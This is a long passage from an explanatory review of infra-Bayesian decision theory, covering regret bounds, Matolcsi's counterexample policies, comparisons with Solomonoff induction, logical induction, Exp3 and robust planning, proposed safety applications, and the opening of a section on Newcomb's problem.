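If a clear gap separates good actions from bad ones, regret grows only with the logarithm of N, which is much slower than √N, though the constants can be enormous. For a two-player game in which the agent must learn the pay-offs, the bound includes the product of the two players' numbers of moves, raised to the power 17/3. If each player has ten moves, this factor is more than 200 billion. The algorithm may do far better than this upper limit, but a bound this large has no practical use as a guarantee.

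*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) develops a more general theory. The paper appeared at the Conference on Learning Theory, one of the main venues in the field, so specialists have refereed it. But the published version is 83 pages long, and the referees may not have checked every proof.

The paper extends the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary hypotheses. Roughly, it measures how much regret an agent must risk on hypotheses that its observations can't yet separate from its current beliefs. If the coefficient is small, the agent can always act in a way that either earns close to the best reward or reveals which hypotheses are wrong.

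Credal sets complicate this in two ways. The first is that one hypothesis can look like another without the reverse being true. A law that puts the chance of rain between 0.2 and 0.8 allows every probability allowed by a law that puts it between 0.4 and 0.5, but not the reverse. Appel and Kosoy therefore use a measure in which the distance from one law to another can differ from the distance back.

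The other complication is that a forecast can fit a true law and still be too optimistic. Suppose a law correctly guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an action that always returns 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 fits the law, so the law can't correct it. Appel and Kosoy build their forecasts with a kind of prediction market in which each law is a bettor. They add a pessimistic bettor that makes money whenever the market's reward forecast is too high.

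The resulting theory determines which classes an agent can learn with regret that grows as N raised to some power below 1, as long as the agent can also make good enough forecasts. It doesn't settle the best rate, and in one case the upper bound grows as N^(3/4) while the lower bound grows as N^(1/2). For the linear problems in Kosoy's thesis, the new method improves the dependence on the number of dimensions from D_Z² to D_Z.

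It also covers tasks in repeated episodes, where the agent sees the current state and Murphy picks the next state's distribution from a credal set. For N episodes of H steps, with n states and k actions, the regret bound is of order H√(n³kN). The best earlier bound grew as N^(2/3), so the new bound is smaller when N is large enough. If both bounds use the same reward scale, and constants and logarithms are ignored, N must exceed n⁷k, which is 40 million episodes for ten states and four actions.

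Neither the thesis nor the 2025 paper deals with computing time. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found an algorithm with regret of order √N that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It applies when the actions and the outcomes each fill a ball, the reward is linear, and each law is a set of linear equations whose solution set is not tangent or nearly tangent to the ball of outcomes.

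The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of the combinations of actions and average outcomes that it treats as possible. When an average outcome falls too far outside the ellipsoid, the algorithm stretches the ellipsoid to include it. Each stretch enlarges the volume by at least a constant factor, so only a small number of stretches can happen. The only parts of the law that the agent may never learn are those that Murphy never uses.

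Small changes to this set-up make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. This is bad news because an agent that sees one of a few possible results each round is a very natural case. Planning is hard too, since even an agent that already knows the true law can't efficiently find its best action. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which planning is easy but learning is still hard.

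Their paper discloses substantial help from AI. The authors proved the hardness results and a weaker bound of order N^(2/3) mostly by themselves, and GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, improved the bound to √N. Language models also drafted the proofs in the appendix from the authors' notes, over many rounds of revision. The use of AI does not make the result wrong, but the result is new, and a specialist should check the appendix before anyone relies on it.

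### Foolish policies with low regret

Requiring low regret rules out a foolish policy only if that policy would do badly under some law in the class. Matolcsi looked for policies that meet this requirement and still behave foolishly in a plausible world.

The simplest example is the policy described earlier that plays an inferior action as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1. Say the agent loses 1 each time it plays the inferior action and nothing when it plays the better one. Against a fair coin, the pattern continues after each flip with probability 1/2, so the expected number of bad moves is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. A biased coin can raise this to at most about 2.15, and so small a number of bad moves is negligible over a long life. But if the observations really do alternate forever, the policy loses 1 every round. A little noise in the observations wouldn't prevent this, because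 a similar policy could keep playing the inferior action despite a slowly growing number of departures from the pattern.

Infra-bandits seem to solve this problem. Suppose the class includes a law that permits any observations. Murphy could then alternate 0 and 1 forever, and the policy would lose 1 per round while a sensible one lost nothing. The policy would have high regret on this law, so requiring low regret would rule it out.

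Matolcsi makes the test harder by adding a loss of 10 whenever the observation is 1. If Murphy alternates the observations, the agent loses an average of 6 a round, 5 from the observations and 1 from the inferior action. If Murphy shows 1 every time, the agent loses 10 a round. The worst case therefore never triggers the policy's flaw, and the policy's regret on the permissive law is low. Under laws that cap the chance of a 1 at 99 per cent, the alternating pattern breaks after at most 200 bad moves on average. The policy therefore has low regret on every infra-bandit, but it still fails in the alternating world.

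Laws with memory exclude this policy, since a law with two states can describe an alternating sequence exactly. Matolcsi's second test uses a sequence that no finite-state law describes exactly. It has a 1 at every square-free position and a 0 everywhere else, where a square-free number is one that no square larger than 1 divides, such as 6. The policy plays the inferior action for as long as it sees this sequence. A classical learner whose hypotheses are all finite-state can have this flaw and still have negligible regret.

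An infra-Bayesian learner can avoid it by using a law that describes only part of the pattern. Every bit of the sequence whose position is divisible by 4 or 9 is 0. A law that requires only this lets Murphy put a 1 at two thirds of the positions (1 − 1/4 − 1/9 + 1/36). The square-free numbers make up 6/π² of all positions, or about 0.608. Murphy can either put a 1 at every permitted position or leave out a few 1s and copy the sequence so that the agent plays the inferior action. The table compares these options for three laws, the second of which is Matolcsi's.

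| Bits that the law sets to 0 | Share of 1s permitted | Loss per round if Murphy uses every permitted 1 | Loss per round if Murphy copies the sequence | Does low regret exclude the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every fourth | 0.750 | 7.50 | 7.08 | No |
| Every fourth and ninth | 0.667 | 6.67 | 7.08 | Yes |
| Every fourth, ninth and twenty-fifth | 0.640 | 6.40 | 7.08 | Yes |

Under the second law, Murphy gives up only 5.9% of the positions by copying the sequence. This reduces the agent's loss by 0.59 a round, but the inferior action increases it by 1, so Murphy prefers to copy. The policy then has a regret of about 0.41 a round, so a learner with low regret can't adopt it. If a 1 added 20 to the agent's loss instead of 10, the second law would no longer be enough, but the third would be.

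This is an advance on the classical theory, because a rough description of the world is now enough for some guarantees that used to require an exact one. Researchers hope that a class of laws small enough for an agent to handle could approximate every environment it is likely to meet, closely enough to exclude failures of this kind, but nobody has proved this. Matolcsi doubts that theoretical work can establish much about which classes are realistic, and calls the guarantees proved so far "pretty weak".

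Kosoy's answer is to look for a prior that covers a rich range of laws and is still tractable to compute with. The 2026 hardness results don't rule out such a prior, but they show that a small extension can make computation intractable.

### False promises and hot stoves

Requiring the agent to follow the single best policy for its prior can also fail to exclude foolish policies, as Matolcsi's third test shows. The losses are the same as before, and the agent's actions have no effect on the bits it sees. The bits spell out a message in Morse code that promises 1,000 turns of zeros if the agent plays the inferior action until turn 1,000. The promise is false. A new message then promises 10,000 turns of zeros if the agent plays the inferior action until turn 10,000, and so on.

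Suppose the agent's prior gives a lot of weight to worlds in which such promises are kept, and very little to any other world that would produce Morse code. After each new message, the agent gives the promise at least an even chance of being true. Obeying means losing 1 now for an even chance of avoiding a loss of 10 about ten times as far into its life. With a discount rate of γ, this looks worthwhile until about turn 0.18/(1 − γ). The agent's effective lifetime is about 1/(1 − γ) turns, so it obeys for about the first 18 per cent of its life. None of its hypotheses contains a trap and the class is learnable, but the class doesn't include the world in which the promises are false.

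An infra-Bayesian agent can fall for the same trick. It reasons that Murphy would never send a message containing harmless zeros unless some law required it. If the prior favours laws that also force Murphy to keep the promise, the agent obeys. The trick depends on a strange prior for both kinds of agent. Matolcsi suspects that a prior favouring simple laws might solve the problem, but it might also solve it for the classical agent, so the test doesn't clearly favour either theory.

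The fourth test concerns the sort of simple rule the theory was supposed to handle well. People learn that a hot stove burns them without modelling the rest of the universe, and an infra-Bayesian agent should be able to do the same. Suppose that touching the stove causes a loss of 1, and that the agent's laws allow everything else to cause a loss of up to 10 a round. One policy is to touch the stove only after a round in which everything else caused a loss of less than 5. Murphy would have to give up more than 5 to gain 1 from this policy, so it has low regret. But in a world where everything else causes a loss of only 3 a round, the agent burns its hand almost every time.

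Matolcsi concedes that the story is somewhat unfair. If the class includes a law that explains most of the good luck, the agent can treat the rest as a trick and stay away from the stove. Matolcsi argues that the problem can't be solved by adding laws under which the stove burns and the average loss from everything else is at most c, even for many values of c, because each law has to specify the period over which to average. A law might require at least 35 good observations in every 100 turns, but ever longer runs of good and bad luck would violate any fixed rule of this kind.

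Averaging over the agent's whole life fails for a different reason. The law would then have to depend on the discount rate. Matolcsi imagines a law under which the stove burns the agent for half its life and then turns things to gold. Testing this would take half a lifetime of burns, however long the agent lived. If the gold came after 10,000 burns instead, testing would take only a small part of a long enough life.

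In the comments under the post, Matolcsi accepted that every learner has to explore and will sometimes get burned. But the agent in the example had already touched the stove many times, and Matolcsi found it odd that a change in the weather could remove the guarantee. Kosoy agreed that a regret bound doesn't stop the agent from touching the stove, but pointed out that natural algorithms with low regret don't behave this way. They pick a law that still looks plausible and follow the best policy for that law, so they would touch the stove only if some plausible law made that worthwhile.

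This is a good reason to expect sensible behaviour from particular algorithms, but it implies that the behaviour comes from the algorithm and doesn't follow from the theorem.

Kosoy then tried to find a stronger requirement that would rule out touching the stove. The agent would have to converge to a "robustly optimal" policy, roughly one that is still the best choice after Murphy has done less harm than it could have. In Kosoy's example, observation q carries a loss of 1 and action b a loss of 0.1, while observation p and action a carry none. If the agent knows nothing about the environment, the worst case is that Murphy always shows q. Always playing a is then optimal, but so is playing b whenever p has just appeared, because in the worst case p never appears. Only always playing a is robustly optimal.

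Kosoy withdrew the proposal in the same comment. Two laws can both be true when one is a more detailed version of the other, and in general no single policy is optimal for both. A weaker requirement would accept any policy that is robustly optimal for some more detailed version of a true law. But in one such version, playing b makes p appear instead of q, so the strange policy becomes acceptable again.

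Kosoy tentatively concluded that an infra-Bayesian agent may sometimes have to touch the stove. With a rich enough prior, the agent can never rule out that touching it has some hidden benefit, and an agent with a perfect model of the world would never be surprised by good luck. This position is coherent, but it gives up part of the original promise that the agent could learn one simple rule and rely on it.

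### Whether the agent is too pessimistic

The agent at the stove becomes reckless after good luck. Critics can also object that an agent planning for a malevolent opponent will be too cautious to be useful. Almost any action in the real world could end in disaster, and if every option has the same terrible worst case, the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. Even in the simple slot-machine experiment by Aryal and colleagues, caution made the infra-Bayesian agent do much worse than a well-informed Bayesian when catastrophes were rare.

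The main reply is that several laws can be true of the same environment, and the agent must have low regret on all of them. Appel and Kosoy point out that such an agent's average reward will be at least close to the best guarantee that any true law in its class provides. The agent has to meet that standard, rather than the worst case under the vaguest law.

The earlier choice between A and B illustrates this. An agent whose only law puts A's risk between 0.3 and 0.4 and B's between 0 and 0.6 picks A. Suppose the agent now faces the same choice every day, and its hypotheses also include a second law, under which B's risk is at most 0.2. Suppose too that the second law is true. The original law is still true, because a risk of at most 0.2 is also below 0.6.

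Under the second law, always playing B guarantees an average loss of at most 0.2, so an agent with low regret on this law must bring its average loss towards 0.2 or less. If it kept playing A, it would lose at least 0.3 a round, and its regret would stay at 0.1 a round or more. It therefore has to try B often enough to discover that B is safer. If B's risk is actually at most 0.1 and the class also contains a law for that limit, the agent must bring its average loss towards 0.1 or less for the same reason. The class can include a law for every possible limit, because the theorem on infra-bandits covers all such classes.

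This answers the general charge of pessimism, but only for laws that hold in every round. Suppose B's risk is 0.1 on nine days out of ten and 0.6 on the tenth, following a fixed schedule too complicated for any of the agent's laws to describe. B's average risk is 0.15, but no limit below 0.6 holds every day, so the best guarantee from a true law is A's 0.4. The simple learner in the infra-bandit proof would settle on B because it compares average losses, but the infra-Bayesian guarantee doesn't ensure this.

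The guarantee may also be too weak to matter for many rounds. Kosoy's thesis quotes a standard bound for ordinary bandits with K actions and rewards between −1 and 1, which limits regret over N rounds to 8√(KN ln N) + 3K. For two actions with fixed risks of 0.3 and 0.2, an agent could play the worse action every time for about 33,000 rounds without exceeding this bound. A good algorithm would normally find the better action much sooner.

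Another problem is that "at most 0.2" is an inequality, and the theorem in Kosoy's thesis allows only equations. With two actions this doesn't matter, because Exp3 handles the problem efficiently. It can matter a great deal with infinitely many actions, where Kosoy reports that simple problems in which each law is an inequality on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. The reply to the charge of pessimism is therefore strongest for small problems that standard bandit algorithms could already solve. For an agent with a very large number of possible actions, no general theorem shows that its excess caution would fade fast enough to be useful.

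## Whether any alternative offers comparable guarantees

Weak guarantees may still be worth having if every other theory has weaker ones. Supporters of infra-Bayesianism argue that an infra-Bayesian agent will exploit any regularity it can represent, even in a world it can't represent as a whole, and that no other theory of agents has a proof of this for decisions.

Demski has defended a version of the claim on LessWrong. If a class of laws is learnable and the true environment satisfies one of them, the agent eventually does as well as one that assumed that law from the start. The environment can even be uncomputable, as long as some of its regularities are computable. Demski added that there was no corresponding result for logical induction, a theory of how a computable reasoner can improve the probabilities it assigns to unproved mathematical statements. He thought such a result might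 be possible but saw "onerous obstacles".

"Any regularity" is too strong, because the theorems exclude traps and learning laws made of inequalities is slow, but what remains of the claim is still substantial.

In another exchange, Demski said infra-Bayesianism has to assume something about the world, because it can't work in a world that calculates what the agent expects and does the opposite. The agent needs a partial model that is both accurate and useful. Demski considers this realistic because simple low-level rules often produce simple large-scale behaviour, so an agent can predict a good deal without modelling every detail. He predicted that infra-Bayesianism would do better than Solomonoff induction if both had limited computing time, because Solomonoff induction has to model everything it observes, while infra-Bayesianism can state partial models.

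Nobody has proved this prediction. Demski also admitted that he didn't know how to draw a sample world from an infra-Bayesian prior, which makes it hard to say precisely which prior fits our world better. The researcher he was debating agreed that the assumption about partial models was reasonable, but thought the work so far had made little progress.

### Bayesian learners and the even bits

Bayesian reinforcement learning covers a narrower range of worlds than infra-Bayesianism. A Bayesian hypothesis is a law that leaves Murphy no choice, and Aryal and colleagues confirmed that their infra-Bayesian agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian one when all its hypotheses are of this kind. The Bayesian approach is simpler to compute and gets better average results when the prior is good, but its main guarantees require the true environment to be among its hypotheses.

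Solomonoff induction has a much longer list, containing every program that could print the observations so far, with more weight on shorter ones. If a program of k bits computes the probabilities that generate the whole sequence, the predictor's expected total squared error is at most about 0.35k plus a constant. But that program has to model everything in the sequence, including the parts that nobody needs to predict. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives the example of a learner that sorts video files into black-and-white and colour films. The sorting rule is simple, but a realistic probability distribution over films would be enormously complex, and it isn't clear what "realistic" would mean.

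Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, proved that Solomonoff induction can learn to predict the bits of a sequence that follow a computable rule, even if the other bits follow none. If a computable rule predicts only some of the bits and is never wrong on a given sequence, the probability that Solomonoff induction assigns to the correct value of those bits tends to 1. The remaining bits can be anything, including a sequence that no computer could generate.

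The proof concerns the programs that contradict the rule. Because the rule is computable, each such program can be made to stop at its first wrong bit, so that it prints only a finite string. The wrong continuation therefore gets about as much weight from programs that stop as it gets in total. Programs that stop give the correct continuation about the same weight, because changing the last bit of a string barely changes how long a program must be to print it. But along any infinite sequence, programs that stop contribute a share of the total weight that tends to zero, so the wrong bit's share of the probability also tends to zero.

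The theorem only holds for a corrected form of the predictor. Some programs never print another bit, so the raw probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. Solomonoff's correction, called normalisation, divides each probability by their sum. Without it, the predictor fails on some sequences in which every bit in an even position repeats the bit before it, because the probability it gives those repeated bits doesn't settle at 1.

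The 2011 proof also relied on an unpublished theorem about programs that stop, which four other mathematicians had shared privately. Bauwens and Kuznetsov couldn't find a public version. Their proof instead uses a game between two players who distribute probability over a branching tree of bit strings, and it also shows how fast the predictor learns.

If a program of k bits can check the pattern, the total error over the first N bits grows no faster than k²·2ᵏ·(log N)², apart from smaller factors. This bound grows slowly with N but very quickly with k, since k²·2ᵏ is already about a trillion when k is 30. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether the exponential factor is necessary. They proved a much better bound for a sorting rule that runs within a fixed time limit, where the total squared error grows only slightly faster than k³.

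The total squared error also stays finite for general patterns. A predictor that always picks the likelier bit has an error of at least 1/2 each time it picks wrongly, so it makes only finitely many mistakes on such a pattern.

Diffractor and Vanessa introduced their theory with a pattern of this kind, so the result bears on the supporters' claim. Solomonoff induction learns this pattern, and every other pattern of exact bits that a computer can check, even in worlds that it can't represent. No infra-Bayesian algorithm is known to learn so wide a range of exact patterns. On this example, infra-Bayesianism has no advantage in what can be learned in principle.

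Infra-Bayesianism has an advantage when the pattern is noisy. Lattimore and colleagues left open the case in which a computable probability distribution generates the selected bits, and expected that case to need a different approach. Bauwens and Kuznetsov's results don't settle the question, because they concern bits that the pattern determines exactly.

An infra-Bayesian agent can handle a simple version of the noisy case. Suppose bits arrive in pairs and the agent must guess the second bit before it sees either. For each probability p, one law requires the second bit to be 1 with probability p, whatever happened before, and places no constraint on the first bit. These laws are infra-bandits with two actions, so the agent can learn the whole class. If p is 0.7 and each wrong guess is a loss of 1, the agent's average loss falls to 0.3, even if the first bits are uncomputable.

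The even-bits theorem also concerns forecasts of a sequence that the predictor doesn't influence. It doesn't extend to the decisions of AIXI, which combines Solomonoff induction with planning, because AIXI's actions affect what it sees next, and good forecasts along the path an agent has taken don't show what would have happened on another path. AIXI's policy is the best on average under its own prior, but this is true by definition and guarantees little in any particular world. Both AIXI and Solomonoff induction are uncomputable, so any practical version would have to be an approximation with its own guarantees.

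### Logical induction

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, treats beliefs as prices in a market. A price of 0.7 for a mathematical statement means the reasoner gives it a probability of 70%. The theory requires that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. An algorithm that meets this requirement exists, but it is far too slow to run, and it produces beliefs without choosing actions.

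Kosoy asked Demski why an agent should care about being exploited by traders if its environment doesn't offer those trades. In Kosoy's view, good beliefs matter because they lead to good decisions, so the standard for beliefs should come from the standard for decisions. Demski agreed that this was a weakness but still thought the approach valuable, because arguments about exploitation keep leading to properties of belief that seem attractive for other reasons.

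Logical induction also allows beliefs to change without new facts, which the infra-Bayesian update rule doesn't. A person can sleep on a problem, for example, and wake up with a firmer opinion. Demski argued that a theory of rational belief should allow such changes. Kosoy's answer is an agent that can run programs and treat their outputs as observations. The agent's beliefs about the physical world, viewed alone, seem to change without evidence, but the evidence came from its computations. Demski preferred a more general description that doesn't need to specify where the hidden evidence comes from.

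Demski and Kosoy also disagreed about which goals a theory should allow. Suppose an agent only wants someone to press a button eventually, and it can always leave the job until tomorrow. If it trusts itself to press the button later, it may never do so. Demski argued informally that an agent using logical induction would press the button, because it would become almost certain that pressing today achieves the goal. He thought it couldn't become equally certain that waiting does, because it would still assign some probability to nobody ever pressing the button. Kosoy wanted a rigorous theorem, and was also sceptical of goals that depend on an unlimited future.

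Kosoy said that a theory with all the advantages of infra-Bayesianism and a wider range of goals would be convincing, but that logical induction didn't provide this. Demski accepted the point, but suspected that a broader theory includes both infra-Bayesianism and logical induction, perhaps one based on a market where the gap between buying and selling prices would serve as an interval of probabilities. Appel and Kosoy borrowed the idea of betting against forecasts for the market of laws in their 2025 paper, but they used it to forecast observations, not to reason about mathematics.

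### Trying whole policies, and playing games

Adversarial bandit methods such as Exp3 challenge the claim more directly, because they guarantee good decisions without assuming that the true environment is on a list. Kosoy has pointed out that they can learn some infra-Bayesian classes. Suppose an agent with a finite list of laws faces separate episodes, and nothing carries over from one to the next. It can find the best policy for each law in advance and let Exp3 choose one of these policies for each episode. If a law is true, its best policy keeps the loss within the guaranteed level in every episode, so Exp3's average loss approaches that level or a lower one.

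The number of policies determines how long this takes. With losses between 0 and 1, a standard bound on Exp3's regret over N episodes and K policies is √(2NK ln K). An agent with 100 laws needs about 92,000 episodes to bring the bound below 0.1 per episode.

An agent without a list of laws would have to try every policy. In an episode with five steps, two actions and two possible observations per step, the agent can face 31 situations, so there are 2³¹ policies, or about two billion. The same calculation gives about nine trillion episodes. Exp3 learns only how well the chosen policy did and discards everything else the episode revealed. Laws let an agent use that information, which is the main reason to prefer them in large problems.

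Exp3's guarantee can also be stronger than the infra-Bayesian one, because it bounds regret against the best single arm in hindsight. In the earlier example of an action that was much riskier every tenth day, Exp3 would bring the average loss close to 0.15, while the best law guaranteed only a loss of at most 0.4.

Yi Tian and colleagues used a different approach and came closer to the infra-Bayesian theorems in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, first posted in 2020. Their learner plays repeated episodes of an unknown game and sees the game's state but not its opponents' moves. They showed that competing with the best response in hindsight is statistically hard in this setting, so they compared the learner with the result it could guarantee against any opponents. They proved that regret against this benchmark grows no faster than about N^(2/3) after N episodes, and that the bound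 doesn't depend on how many moves the opponents have.

Kosoy reasonably reads this as an infra-Bayesian result, because the opponents' possible moves determine a set of probabilities for the next state and the learner judges its policy by the worst case. Appel and Kosoy later improved the rate to √N. Tian and colleagues had already proved a guarantee of the same type using standard game theory, so this type of guarantee isn't unique to infra-Bayesianism.

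One of the theory's developers has also described an unpublished theorem that bears on this overlap. It concerns a series of increasingly strict requirements, each of which sets a minimum expected reward for every possible environment. According to the theorem, under mild assumptions, there is an infra-Bayesian hypothesis whose optimal policy meets the strictest requirement that any policy can meet. If that's right, almost any guarantee that a rival theory offers can be translated into infra-Bayesian terms. This would make the theory a useful common language, but someone would still have to prove that an agent can learn the hypothesis and find the policy.

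### What was already known

The oldest alternative is imprecise probability, the field that infra-Bayesianism draws on. Its models have "a long pedigree", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, and Aryal and colleagues name books by Isaac Levi (1980) and Peter Walley (1991) among the field's foundations. The deflationary view is that infra-Bayesianism gives new names to this older work, but Aryal and colleagues point out that an infradistribution carries constants that a credal set lacks.

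The theory's founders concede part of the deflationary view. They took credal sets from the older field and acknowledge that economists had the update rule first. They see their contribution as the study of how an agent that makes many choices can learn which credal set applies, and how much it loses while learning. In AXRP's episode 14 (2022), Kosoy described non-realizability as little studied in reinforcement learning specifically. The founders also consider their treatment of puzzles about predictors and their extension of the theory to physicalism new.

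Robust planning is closely related to infra-Bayesianism. Two papers from 2005, one by Garud Iyengar and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed how to find the policy with the best worst-case performance when the probabilities of moving between states lie within known sets. The designer has to supply those sets, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent can start with many candidate sets and learn to do as well as the true ones allow.

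In *Credal Learning Theory* (2024), Michele Caprio and colleagues study a learner that infers a credal set from several sets of training data, which may come from different distributions. They bound the error of its predictions on new data, including in the non-realizable case, where no available model fits perfectly. However, the bound concerns prediction from data that the learner didn't influence. An agent that has to explore affects the data it receives, so it needs a further guarantee.

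Kosoy has also compared infra-Bayesianism with frequentism, which defines probability as the long-run frequency of an event. That definition fails when the frequency never settles, as in the earlier sequence of heads and tails in runs of doubling length, where the share of heads keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. Kosoy suggests replacing the missing limit with the smallest convex set containing every value the frequency keeps returning to, which here would be the interval from 1/3 to 2/3. The theory offers long-run guarantees, as frequentist statistics does, but like Bayesian statistics it still defines a best policy when the prior isn't learnable and no such guarantee exists.

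Other decision rules can use the same sets. One of them, minimax regret, minimises the most by which the chosen action could turn out worse than an alternative. In the earlier choice between action A, with a risk between 0.3 and 0.4, and action B, with a risk between 0 and 0.6, A could turn out worse than B by up to 0.4, and B worse than A by up to 0.3. Minimax regret therefore picks B, whereas the infra-Bayesian rule picks A. Asked about such alternatives, one of the theory's developers replied that minimax regret reduces to the ordinary worst-case rule if hypotheses may depend on what the agent values. The constants in an infradistribution can make the necessary adjustment by offsetting each environment's reward against the best reward available there.

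Cole Wyeth, who works on AIXI with Hutter, reached imprecise probability by accident. Solomonoff's raw probabilities add up to less than 1, and researchers have often interpreted the missing part as the chance that the agent dies. In *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* (2025), Wyeth instead treats it as probability that the agent hasn't assigned to anything. He spent months developing a way to calculate expected rewards under this interpretation, then learned that it was the Choquet integral, a standard tool of imprecise probability.

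For example, suppose the predictor gives the next bit a probability of 0.5 of being 0 and 0.3 of being 1, which leaves 0.2 unassigned. A 0 earns the agent 10 and a 1 earns nothing. If the missing 0.2 means death, with no further reward, the expected reward is 5. If Murphy may assign the 0.2 to either bit, he puts it on 1, and the expected reward is again 5. But if a 1 earns −2, the death interpretation gives 4.4, while Murphy can reduce the expected reward to 4. The two calculations agree in Wyeth's setting if rewards are never negative and the worst possible future earns zero.

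Wyeth and Hutter applied this idea to AIXI agents with more general goals in a paper updated in December 2025. They treated the defective probabilities as credal sets and obtained agents that maximise worst-case reward. A researcher starting from AIXI can therefore arrive at the same decision rule as Kosoy and Appel. This supports the view that the rule is natural, though it doesn't provide the regret bounds that AIXI lacks.

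Wyeth's interpretation also offers an explanation for the even-bits theorem. Normalisation distributes the unassigned probability among the programs that make predictions, which makes sense if it only represents ignorance. Wyeth wondered whether a predictor designed to treat the unassigned probability as imprecise might learn even faster.

The joke in Wyeth's title is about his own integral. He mentions infra-Bayesianism only in passing, so the post isn't evidence that Kosoy and Appel's learning results were already known. His more relevant criticism is that he sees no obvious philosophical reason to be pessimistic about what one doesn't know. A commenter replied that an agent can't optimise the parts of the world it doesn't understand, so it should expect worse results there than in the parts it controls. That justifies some pessimism, but not always assuming the worst. The infra-Bayesian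 reply is that planning for the worst case makes a guarantee possible, and that planning for the best or average case provides nothing similar.

*Against Infrabayesianism*, a more openly hostile post, appeared on LessWrong in July 2025 under the name tailcalled. It takes about a minute to read, too short to examine the theorems in any detail. Readers gave it a score of −15 and left four comments. The low score is weak evidence about the theory either way, since the votes came from the forum where most of the theory was published.

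The table compares the approaches by what they guarantee and what limits them:

| Approach | Worlds covered | Guarantee | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | Those on the agent's list, without traps | Low regret if the class is learnable | Can fail badly outside the list |
| Solomonoff induction | Any sequence with a pattern of exact bits that a computer can check | Forecasts of those bits become correct | Uncomputable, and the noisy case isn't covered |
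| AIXI | Computable environments | Best average reward under its own prior | Uncomputable, with no general regret bound |
| Logical induction | Mathematical statements | No efficient trader can exploit its beliefs without limit | Extremely slow, and doesn't choose actions |
| Exp3 | Repeated choices, with no assumption about how losses arise | Average loss close to that of the best single arm | Very slow when each arm is one of many policies |
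| Robust planning | Those within known sets of probabilities | Best worst-case result | The designer has to supply the sets |
| Tian and colleagues | Repeated games with visible states and unseen opponents | Average reward close to what the learner could guarantee | Regret of order N^(2/3), and only for separate episodes |
| Credal learning theory | Data from a range of distributions | Bounded prediction error | The learner's choices don't affect its data |
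| Infra-Bayesianism | Those that satisfy a law in a learnable class | Average loss close to the best guarantee under any true law | Efficient algorithms for few classes, and often slow learning |

A modest version of the supporters' claim is true. None of the other approaches combines uncertainty about which partial description is true, actions that affect later observations, and a bound on regret across such a wide range of classes. But for many of the problems infra-Bayesian researchers have solved, an older method already gives a similar guarantee, sometimes with a faster algorithm. A funder who wants a better algorithm for one of those problems should start with the older method. The case for infra-Bayesianism is stronger for someone who wants a single theory of agents.

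### Who has built on the theory

David Dalrymple, who designed the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the best-known researcher outside Kosoy's group to have planned a use for the theory. A detailed account of his plan appeared on LessWrong in April 2023. Experts and AI systems would build a mathematical model of the part of the world an AI system could affect, and people would state which outcomes are unacceptable. The AI system would then have to prove that its proposed actions keep the risk of those outcomes below an agreed limit.

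No such model could be complete, but infra-Bayesian hypotheses would let the modellers leave some probabilities open, and the proof would have to hold for every value the model permits. This would be an important application if it worked. But checking a plan against a fixed credal set doesn't require an agent to learn anything, so Dalrymple's proposal mostly needs the worst-case rule, which older theories of imprecise probability also provide. His interest is therefore better evidence that the representation is useful than that the regret bounds are useful.

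The 2023 account also can't show that the programme relies on infra-Bayesianism in 2026. A funder who treats Dalrymple's plan as a reason to support the theory should ask ARIA which current projects use it, and whether ordinary credal sets would be enough for those projects.

In 2026, Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement-learning agent, for problems in which the environment has no memory. An infradistribution can contain infinitely many pairs of a measure and a constant, but most of them never determine the worst case, so the agent stores only the corner points of the part that does. Because the basic update keeps straight lines straight, it creates no new corners, and the agent can update only the stored points.

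This makes the theory practical for small problems with finitely many outcomes. The nearest older methods for such problems are Exp3 and robust planning, but Aryal and colleagues made their main comparisons with classical Bayesian and reinforcement-learning agents. Testing all these agents on the same problems, especially ones where the environment has memory, would give a funder more direct evidence of what the extra mathematics adds.

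## Which problems about agents it resolves

Infra-Bayesianism would be valuable if it solved problems about agents that older theories leave open, even when an older algorithm learns just as well. Kosoy told AXRP in 2021 that it "basically solves all the paradoxes" about predictors discussed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Matolcsi went through the problems one by one in his 2023 critical review and was less impressed. He very rarely found a desirable property that researchers had proved for infra-Bayesian agents but not for AIXI. In retrospect, he didn't find this surprising, since the problems are hard and basically two people had worked on them for a few years. He also noted that Kosoy had never claimed one theory would solve them all.

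Researchers have published more since then, so some of these verdicts are kinder than his:

| Problem | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Acting well in worlds missing from the agent's list | Partly resolved, by the learning theorems |
| Choosing well when something predicts the agent | Resolved in principle for repeated problems that meet one condition |
| Dealing with other learning agents | Partly resolved |
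| The agent's model of itself | Partly resolved, by an extension with few proofs about learning |
| Reasoning about actions the agent won't take | Partly resolved |
| Traps | Not attempted |
| A broad prior that an agent can compute with | Partly resolved, for a few narrow classes |
| Learning what people value | Not attempted in the core theory |
| When people's own credences should be imprecise | Not attempted |

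### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor called Omega offers an agent two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted the agent would take only that box, and nothing if Omega predicted the agent would take both. The agent knows all this, and in the simplest version Omega is never wrong.

An agent using causal decision theory considers only what its action will cause. The money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, so the agent takes both boxes, which gains an extra $1,000 either way. An agent using evidential decision theory treats its own choice as evidence, and taking only the opaque box is conclusive evidence that it is full, so the agent takes only that box. The causal agent leaves with $1,000 and the evidential agent with $1,000,000.

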